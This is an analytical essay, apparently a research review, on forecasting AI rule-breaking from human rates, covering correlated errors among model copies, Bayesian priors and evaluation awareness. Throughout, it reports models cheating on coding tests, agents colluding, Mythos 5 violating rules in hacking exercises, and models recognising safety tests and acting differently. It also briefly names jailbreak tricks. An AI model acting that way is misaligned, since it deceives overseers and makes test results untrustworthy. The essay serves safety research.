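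The findings on influence also lack a human comparison. Drawing on research into social norms, Vaid argues that agents respond to approved violations much as people do, but that research did not use these tasks. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% followed it. Programmers who saw a colleague's cheat accepted might do so nearly as often, or much less often. Without figures for programmers, we cannot say whether cheating spreads more readily among copies than among people in the same position. We also cannot say whether ten failed submissions would raise a person's rate of cheating by more than the five percentage points that Zhong and colleagues found in models.

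Comparing programmers with models directly would be practical. Ozer and Nti's 600 runs cost $14.23, and programmers would need 100 hours to do 600 of these small tasks if each took ten minutes. Researchers would need to recruit many programmers and give each only one task, because a person who had found one faulty test would look for another in the next task, whereas each new copy of a model starts without that experience.

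## How alike the failures of AI models are

The copying objection depends on copies of one model failing in the same situations. In some of the coding experiments, nearly all the copies did, but the researchers had chosen conditions likely to produce large effects. Studies of ordinary errors provide broader evidence. They compare many models, or many runs of one model, on thousands of exam questions and simulated tasks.

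Not every error is a norm violation. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong breaks no rule, and some errors come from being too careful. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) attributes 80% of the errors OpenAI's GPT-6.1 made in simulated customer service to caution, such as writing back to a customer instead of making a change the customer had just confirmed. Studies of errors are still relevant to violations, because shared training could make models similar in both. But a model might get the same chemistry question wrong every time and cheat only occasionally, so similarity in errors is a rough guide to similarity in violations.

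### Different models, same wrong answers

Companies that use one model to check another assume that the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using data from two public leaderboards that rank models by exam scores. On Stanford University's leaderboard, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. On Hugging Face's, 349 models had answered 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

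Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

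More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 percentage points more often than two average ones. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal.

Some of this likeness may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues note that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are nearly right. A mistake in the answer key would also make models' failures look alike, because every model that knew the right answer would be marked wrong for giving it. People would probably choose many of the same wrong answers, though the leaderboards contain no human answers for comparison. But Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's study of creative tasks, in which language models' responses resembled one another much more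 than people's did.

The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed. It doesn't measure how often they fail on the same question, so it is also different from the correlation ρ used earlier.

### One applicant, turned away everywhere

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a job market. Each firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, all 20 would interview the same people and the other 75% would get none.

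Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and human recruiters would have rejected them too. Some applicants can also benefit when firms use similar models. In another simulation, each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because those the model favoured received several offers and could choose. But firms hired fewer of the best applicants when they shared a model. They did best when each used one of the latest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more to firms than variety.

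Similar failures across AI models do more harm when giving an applicant a low score itself breaks a norm. A recruiter who unlawfully marks down older applicants harms those who apply to one firm, and they can apply elsewhere. A model with the same bias would mark them down at every firm that uses it, and perhaps at firms that use other models.

### Agents that go wrong in the same places

Agents have to choose a chain of actions, unlike models that answer exam questions or score résumés. Li and colleagues studied 17 fast systems that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. The tests covered 19,663 moments in tasks such as household chores, text games and customer service. For each moment, the researchers asked a system what to do next and separately asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. This let them identify errors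 where a system answered all the factual questions correctly but still chose the wrong action.

Fourteen of the systems chose correctly more than half the time. They sometimes chose wrongly even with the facts right, and 56% of these errors came at moments where at least seven of the 14 made one. That share was only 16% when the researchers shuffled each system's errors among comparable moments. All 14 failed at the same 141 moments, while the shuffled data predicted no moments where all 14 would fail. GPT-6.1, a slower model that reasons before it answers, chose correctly 88% of the time overall but only 40% at those 141 moments.

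At least six of the 14 systems share one base model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Some choices counted as shared errors were also sound. Li and colleagues worked out the best course of action exactly in three of the simulated environments and found that between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" choices were as good as the approved one. Good systems that all made the same sound choice would appear to fail together if that choice was marked wrong. Most of the real errors did little harm. In the household tasks, 86% to 90% of them added at most one step.

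In one part of the test, which dealt more directly with norms, the researchers changed a stated policy. The systems usually read the new version correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. As in the coding experiments, models did not always follow rules they knew.

### Two copies compared with two different models

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct test of copying by varying whether two agents shared a model. The agents did small retail and finance jobs under rules such as a refund policy, a transaction limit and a mandatory disclaimer. A program checked whether each agent met every binding requirement. Many of the failures were therefore norm violations, though others were arithmetic mistakes.

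In the main experiment, one agent, always Mistral Small 24B, passed its work to a second agent. The researchers ran 6,000 jobs in each condition. When the second agent was a copy of the first, the first failed on 39.4% of jobs and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of jobs, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent.

| Second agent | Jobs where both failed, as a share of those where either did | Correlation ρ |
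|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first (Mistral Small 24B) | 90% | 0.92 |
| A smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B) | 74% | 0.75 |
| A model from another company (Gemma 3 12B) | 79% | 0.82 |

Replacing the copy with a different model reduced the likeness, but most of it remained. Using another company's model did not reliably reduce it further. On a measure that does not depend on how often each agent fails, the two replacements were about equally similar to the first agent. The table seems to favour the same company's model, Ministral, because it failed on 51% of jobs, often alone, which lowers both of the table's measures.

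In a handoff, one agent's bad work can cause the next to fail, so the researchers also had agents do the same job without seeing each other's work. In one such setup, when at least one of two copies failed a job, both failed 83% of the time, compared with about 64% when Gemma replaced one of the copies. The published figures imply a ρ of about 0.84 between the copies. By the earlier formula, 1,000 such copies would be equivalent to little more than one independent worker.

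A majority vote among copies therefore reduces failures only slightly. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three copies each fail 39% of the time. The majority would fail 34% of the time if these failures were independent, but about 37% of the time if they were correlated as in the experiment.

These results may overstate how alike copies are in other kinds of work. The researchers limited the randomness in the models' choice of words and allowed only short answers, both of which make copies' answers more alike. They also used small models and only six kinds of task. If one kind was too hard for all of the models, even unrelated models would have failed on it together.

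### Systematic and scattered errors

Other evidence suggests that copies of a model often fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that every copy shares, and variance is the part that differs from copy to copy. Suppose a customer is owed a $100 refund and many copies of a model process the same claim. Bias contributes the squared difference between their average payment and $100 to the average squared error. Variance contributes the average squared difference between each payment and that average.

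| Refunds paid | Average | Systematic part | Scattered part | Total error | Scattered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pay $110 | $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Half pay $114, half $98 | $106 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| Half pay $110, half $90 | $100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The total error is the same in every row, but the consequences differ. If a company's copies all pay $110 on claims worth $100, it loses $10 on every claim. If half pay $110 and half pay $90, the overpayments and underpayments cancel out, although every customer receives the wrong amount.

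Hägele and colleagues call the scattered share "error-incoherence". They measured it on exam questions, software repairs and questions about safety, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all old models by late 2026. The scattered share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

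Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, more scattered. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails on hard tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a thousand copies working on long, difficult tasks would tend to go wrong in different ways, which would weaken the copying objection.

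### Criticism of the "hot mess" study

Most of the published criticism concerns the paper's conclusions, not its measurements. In the blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that the scattered share doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model with very small errors would count as highly incoherent if its systematic errors were smaller still. He also argued that the results on model size gave little support to the paper's claims about much more capable AI.

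In replies to the post, the paper's authors acknowledged that they had overstated some implications, and they revised their own blog post. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. They stood by their finding that errors become more scattered as tasks get longer.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what causes that pattern. A long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short argument can, whichever model writes it, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. This matters for theories about how models work, but less for a forecast, because copies that meet such questions at work would give varied answers either way.

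Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to using the study to set policy. The study's method needs a known right answer, which much real work lacks, and a model can give consistent answers while drifting from the facts. Kinne has a stake in the problem because she founded a company developing a way to detect such drift. But Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on their method.

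Scattered errors may also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that understands the situation and still chooses badly. Its author predicts that losing track causes most of the scatter in long runs. Nobody has tested this on the hot mess paper's data, but it fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was less likely to heed a reminder after taking a few more steps. If the prediction is right, copies of a model would share a tendency to forget their instructions, even if they acted differently afterward.

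### How both findings can be true

Suppose each copy has a probability p of violating a norm on a given task. If a violation counts as 1 and no violation as 0, the average outcome is p, so the systematic part is p² and the scattered part is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so the scattered share of the total is 1 − p.

Across many tasks, the systematic share equals the probability that if one copy commits a violation, another copy given the same task will too. The earlier formula for ρ also uses this probability, so the two measures of similarity, the systematic share and ρ, can be converted into each other.

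A model's errors can be mostly scattered while its copies are still much too alike to count as independent. Suppose copies commit violations on 1% of tasks on average, and 90% of the error is scattered. When one copy commits a violation, another copy given the same task does so 10% of the time, which is ten times the average rate. In this case ρ is about 0.09, and 1,000 copies on the same task are equivalent to about 11 independent workers.

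How alike the failures are depends on the situation. Copies of a model share weights, but they can differ in their instructions, what they have read so far, their tools and the random choice of each word. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept most of these the same. In their setup without a handoff, when one copy failed, the other failed too about 90% of the time, so only about 10% of the error was scattered. Hägele and colleagues let models reason at length, so one early difference in wording could change everything that followed. On the exam questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

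However, copies that take different routes through a long task can still break the same rule if every permitted route is closed. Mythos 5's violation rate in UK AISI's live exercise was 21%, which means that 79% of the error was scattered. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, where no permitted route led to the solution, the rate was 82%, so only 18% was scattered.

### Little evidence from everyday use

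All of these measurements come from exams, simulations and tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, warned that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, but said that evidence from deployed systems "remains limited". The incidents of the following summer added some evidence, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were taking tests at the time. Waymo's cars were in public service, but nobody has published how often a second car failed in the same place as the first.

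How alike AI models' failures are matters to much of the economy because leading models are so expensive to develop. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), if development stays this expensive, a small number of similar models will power many of the world's agents, which would then share weaknesses and biases.

Shared failures are hard to see from inside one organisation. If the same fault leads 20 firms to reject an applicant, each firm's records show a single rejection that looks like any other. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several firms use the same or similar ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that detecting failures that build up across many agents will take measures "that no single party can implement alone".

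Some of the work needs no such cooperation. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboards to track how similar models' errors are, since leaderboards already have the models' answers. A developer could do something similar for copies of its own model. It could find tasks that many customers had set in nearly the same form, then count how often a second copy broke a rule on a task where one copy already had.

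## Whether human rates of rule-breaking are still evidence about AI

A company that wants a model to process its expense claims may know that its clerks broke a rule on 1% of claims last year. The simplest forecast, that the model will also break it on 1%, assumes that the model is about as scrupulous as a typical clerk, makes about as many attempts at a difficult claim, and has similar reasons to behave. Each assumption can fail on its own, so the clerks' rate may be fairly good evidence on one question about the model and very poor evidence on another.

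### What a human rate contains

The clerks' 1% depends on how likely a typical clerk is to break the rule on one attempt, how much clerks differ, how soon they give up on a claim they can't settle, and what they expect to happen if someone catches them. Copying and persistence change only some of these.

| Part of the human rate | Effect of copying | Effect of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance per attempt | None, when averaged over many models | May rise as failures accumulate |
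| Differences between people | Disappear among copies in the same situation, apart from chance | Still affect how fast new violators appear |
| Giving up after a few failures | Every copy has the same tendency, whatever it is | Disappears unless training or a limit restores it |
| Sanctions and reputation | Removing one copy leaves the others unchanged | No direct effect |

### Why the number of attempts matters more than copying

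Copying alone doesn't change the expected number of violations, so an insurer that covered many unrelated models could still use the average for human clerks. That average is less reliable when models make more attempts than clerks do, because the number of clerks who would break the rule over 300 attempts can't be estimated from the records of clerks who give up after three.

Counting violations per attempt instead of per claim would help, but the rate on early attempts may not hold for later ones. Mythos 5, for example, became less likely to follow a reminder of the rules within a few steps of reading it.

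Human rates are more useful when the task determines how many chances there are to break a rule. For example, a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. The human rate per stopped bus would be a reasonable first guess for a new robotaxi, but no one has measured it.

### Ten thousand people and one model

Suppose researchers observe 10,000 people once each and 100 of them break a rule. The average rate is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. That average comes from 10,000 dispositions, but a company that deploys one model uses a single disposition everywhere. Even a precise human average does little to identify which disposition the company has.

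If models' rates varied as in the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution used earlier, half the models would almost never break the rule, while about one in forty would break it on more than 10% of attempts. A company with one of the worst models would face more than 100 violations per 1,000 claims, even though a company with one of the better models would see little reason to worry.

Models do seem to differ this sharply on some kinds of misconduct. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes simulated markets in which prompts encouraged agents to collude. Some of the models acting as buyers colluded in almost every market and every repetition, while others consistently refused, so an average rate would not describe any of them. The model an agent ran on mattered more than how the market worked. Ozer and Nti likewise found that the choice of model accounted for about half of the variation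 in cheating on their coding tasks.

A good objection to treating a model as a single draw is that its disposition can change from one kind of situation to another. Claude Opus 5 went ahead in none of the continuations of one Anthropic transcript and in nearly all the continuations of another. A company that uses one model for hundreds of different jobs is therefore sampling many dispositions, and the overall violation rate should be steadier than the rate on any one job.

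In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), an experiment on learned misconduct, copies of GPT-6 Luna that had learned to collude with a partner accepted 50 of 60 verdicts without seeing the supporting log, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh copies. Yet none covered for the partner when an auditor questioned them, and when told that work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 episodes. The samples are small and come from one model, but the results suggest that breaking one rule can be weak evidence about whether an AI will break others. Following one rule would likewise be weak evidence that it will follow others.

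Models are also not random draws from the human population. Developers test them before choosing which to release, and this should remove some of the worst dispositions. Training that rewards only what a program can check may add other bad ones. Spreading the work over ten models would not give the company ten independent draws either, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answers.

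### Harm that depends on several agents

The company can't tell from the clerks' average rate how often many violations will happen at once. To estimate that from human records, it would need to know how correlated the clerks' violations are, then replace that correlation with the one among AI copies, which may be much higher.

Some harms don't require any individual agent to break a rule. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a fixed daily allowance for using an online service. Suppose the allowance covers 10,000 requests and each of 1,000 agents needs 20. One agent making 20 requests would be harmless, but together the agents use up the allowance halfway through their work, and all their tasks stall. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Reid and colleagues cite, language models shared renewable resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they quickly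 used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that a population of agents can misbehave even if each agent passes its tests alone. It cites experiments in which agents divided up a market without being told to, and others in which groups developed biases that researchers could not trace to any single member.

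People also overfish and fix prices, so human evidence is relevant, but it has to be evidence about groups. Even group rates may not carry over to AI. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms. Where only two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms were simpler than language models, but a forecast of their prices based on the stations' earlier conduct would still have been badly wrong.

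### Rates measured under the threat of sanctions

A clerk who fudges a claim risks their job and reputation, and the clerks' 1% reflects that risk. Dismissal does not deter an agent. Reid and colleagues point out that a reputation system might, but only if the agent keeps the same identity. Otherwise, one with a bad record can come back under a new name.

AI agents can depart from what their instructions were meant to achieve, much as an employee might ignore instructions. Reid and colleagues warn against assuming that these failures have "the same prevalence and plausibility as they would for human workers". An agent may not know an organisation's standards unless someone supplies them, faces no real consequences for breaking them, and may struggle to balance them against its other instructions. These are all reasons to expect agents to fail more often than humans, though Reid and colleagues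 don't estimate how much more often.

The size of the correction depends on how much of human restraint comes from sanctions. The die-roll experiments suggest that much human honesty survives even when nobody can tell who has lied. The rate of rule-breaking among people who knew nobody could catch them is a better starting point for a forecast about AI than the rate in a closely supervised office.

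Supervision can also affect a model. Ozer and Nti's notice about a human auditor made one of their models cheat less often. Developers can penalise a violation during training and so change every future copy. Employers lack this remedy, because punishing one clerk deters the others only if they hear about it and think it could happen to them.

### How quickly tests outweigh the human rate

A company can use the human rate as a starting estimate and revise it as test results come in. Statisticians call the starting estimate a *prior*. Suppose the company uses Beta(0.1, 9.9), with its average of 1%, and treats the model as one draw from it. If each test run either contains a violation or doesn't, the revised estimate is:

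(0.1 + number of violations) / (10 + number of runs)

The prior based on human evidence has two parameters, 0.1 and 9.9. They add up to 10, so the human evidence counts for as much as ten test runs. After 100 runs without a violation, the estimated violation rate is 0.1/110, or about 0.09%. After three violations in ten runs, it is 3.1/20, or 15.5%. The human evidence has half the weight in the estimate after ten runs and about a tenth after 100.

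The prior gets so little weight because people vary widely in how often they break the rule. If everyone broke it at nearly the same rate, the human average would help predict the next worker's behavior much better and should get more weight. Researchers need to observe the same people repeatedly to choose the weight properly.

A company could make a serious mistake by treating the survey of 10,000 people as 10,000 observations of the model itself. Its prior would then be Beta(100, 9,900), which also has an average of 1%, but hardly any test result could change the estimate.

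| Test results | Estimate if the human evidence counts as 10 runs | Estimate if it counts as 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 1% |
| No violations in 100 runs | 0.09% | 0.99% |
| 3 violations in 10 runs | 15.5% | 1.03% |
| 9 violations in 43 runs | 17% | 1.09% |

The last row uses the real counts for Mythos 5 in UK AISI's live hacking exercise. The 1% is only an illustration, and a hacking exercise is a much stronger temptation than an expense claim. But a company that still estimated a rate of 1.09% after seeing nine violations in 43 runs would be ignoring its best evidence.

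After 100 clean runs, there is still about a 2% chance that the model's true rate of rule-breaking is above 1%, because the original distribution included a few very bad models and some of those would pass 100 runs by luck. With 1,000 copies at work, that chance may justify further tests.

If an earlier model has already done the job, its record is probably a better prior than the clerks'. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour, and compared the forecasts with the assumption that each kind would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds, but no better on average. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. An old model's record is therefore a strong guide until something changes, as when a software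 release altered how Waymo's cars treated school buses.

### Tests that resemble the work

The formula assumes that each test run is like the runs the company wants to predict. Suppose 98 of the 100 test claims were straightforward and only two had a missing receipt and an urgent deadline. If clerks and models break the rule only in difficult cases like those two, and the human rate of 1% is for such cases, then only two of the test runs are relevant. The company's estimate should be 0.1/12, or about 0.8%.

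The length of a test also matters. OpenAI argues that a test should match real use in both its mix of tasks and the length of its runs. It reached that view after pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks. It then turned the model's observed failures into tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production. A company that tests its model for ten minutes and then lets it work for days has measured the rate of rule-breaking over only the first few attempts, and the clerks' records are a poor guide for the same reason.

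A test can also be harsher than real work. Anthropic notes that UK AISI's exercise ran without the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's generally released models. Testers may not know how harsh a test is. In another hacking exercise, a configuration error made the task impossible, and UK AISI says the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to cheat.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a realistic test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the full report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that help overseers catch misconduct are weakening,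 some faster than they had expected.

Chinese models have changed in the same direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the group Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

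A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it affects what the model does. Anthropic had investigators look inside its models for signs that this suspicion had shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for publishing very little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results.

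Two attempts to measure the effect gave different answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice describes it as a couple of days' work.

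Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its performance in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

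A company therefore can't assume that tests always make a model look better than it is, or apply one standard correction to the results. Even experts with the same evidence can disagree about what a good result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The newer models' clean runs are good evidence about their conduct at work if training was responsible, but not if they recognised the test.

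In the earlier calculation, if a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 clean runs, and suspicion alone explains its good behaviour in all 96, only four runs are informative. The estimate is then 0.1/14, or about 0.7%. This is close to the human rate the company started with, and eight times the 0.09% that the full 100 runs would give. The assumption is extreme, and if half of the suspicious runs are informative, the estimate falls to about 0.16%.

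A violation in a test is harder to dismiss than a clean run. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real, and it could do the same in real use. But Hsu and Arnesen's results give reason not to assume that violations are as frequent in use as in a test. A violation in a test shows that the model will break the rule under some conditions, and the company still has to find out how common those conditions are.

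Records of real use avoid much of this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in evaluations built from real conversations as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional tests. But the main part of their study excluded business accounts, file attachments and OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about agents doing long office tasks. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators usually cannot see such conversations because they are private. Public collections of chats gave weaker but still useful forecasts.

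### What human evidence is still good for

These limits on testing are one reason to keep the human evidence. Another is that models learn from human text, and some human patterns reappear in them. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes several. A small change in the wording of a request can change a model's answer, much as the wording of a survey question changes people's answers. Some of the best ways to get a model to break its rules resemble tricks that work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that a request is only a joke.

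But their main argument is that AI mistakes are strange. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, more often when tired or distracted, and they often admit when they don't know something. They wrote that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, without clustering around particular topics, and with as much confidence as when the models are right. If AI violations were scattered this way, human experience would be a poor guide to where to look for them.

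Later evidence does not support the claim about clustering for violations, because the models in Phan and colleagues' tests cheated far more on some kinds of work than on others. Schneier and Sanders also wrote that users can ask a model the same question repeatedly because machines can't get frustrated as people do. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found a "going badly" pattern inside some models. It need not be frustration in the human sense, but human frustration would have been a reason to look for it.

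Writers on AI alignment forums disagree more broadly about human analogies, often about whether evolution is a precedent for training an AI. Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, calling evolution "a very bad reference class", or set of past cases, for predicting how AI capabilities will develop. Evolution shaped how people learn, but each person started learning from scratch and took billions of small learning steps for each step evolution took. Developers don't train models in this two-level way, so Pope argues that a sudden jump in human abilities is no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

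The two participants in another forum dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, disagree about whether humans are an example of alignment succeeding or failing. One points to the success of the species, which scores more than 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. The other replies that people knowingly pass up many chances to spread their genes, so evolution failed to make that their goal. They largely agree about the facts but choose different measures of success, much as Waymo and its critics count violations differently.

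Neither debate is about rates of rule-breaking at work, but Pope's argument gives a useful test for those too. A past case is a good guide to a new one to the extent that the same process produces both. Training on human text helps produce a model's conduct, so it is plausible that models and people respond to a situation in similar ways. Fatigue, fear of dismissal and competing demands on time don't help produce it, so human rates of rule-breaking that depend on them should not carry over to models. Other contributors to these forums note that people deceive one another much less than they could. If so, learning what produces that restraint may be more useful than copying the resulting rate.

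Human evidence is therefore more useful for choosing which situations to test than for estimating how often AI will break rules. Studies of people suggest testing approved misconduct by colleagues and vague instructions from someone who would profit from a lie, and both changed models' behaviour in experiments. Reid and colleagues note that bargaining in bad faith, tacit collusion and the overuse of shared resources also have long-studied human counterparts, so a company whose agents will trade with other firms' agents already has situations to test.

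That list would still be incomplete. Schneier and Sanders describe researchers who got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words with keyboard symbols, a trick that would not work on any person. A tester who relied only on human experience would be unlikely to try it. Some tests have to be based on failures seen in the models themselves, as OpenAI's were after its long-running model misbehaved.

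Human experience also suggests remedies, but these need testing too. Reid and colleagues cite classic research showing that communities can preserve a shared resource through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with each offence. Penalties may not deter an agent that has nothing to lose. A quota built into the software would still work, because it limits what each copy can take, whatever its disposition and however long it keeps trying.
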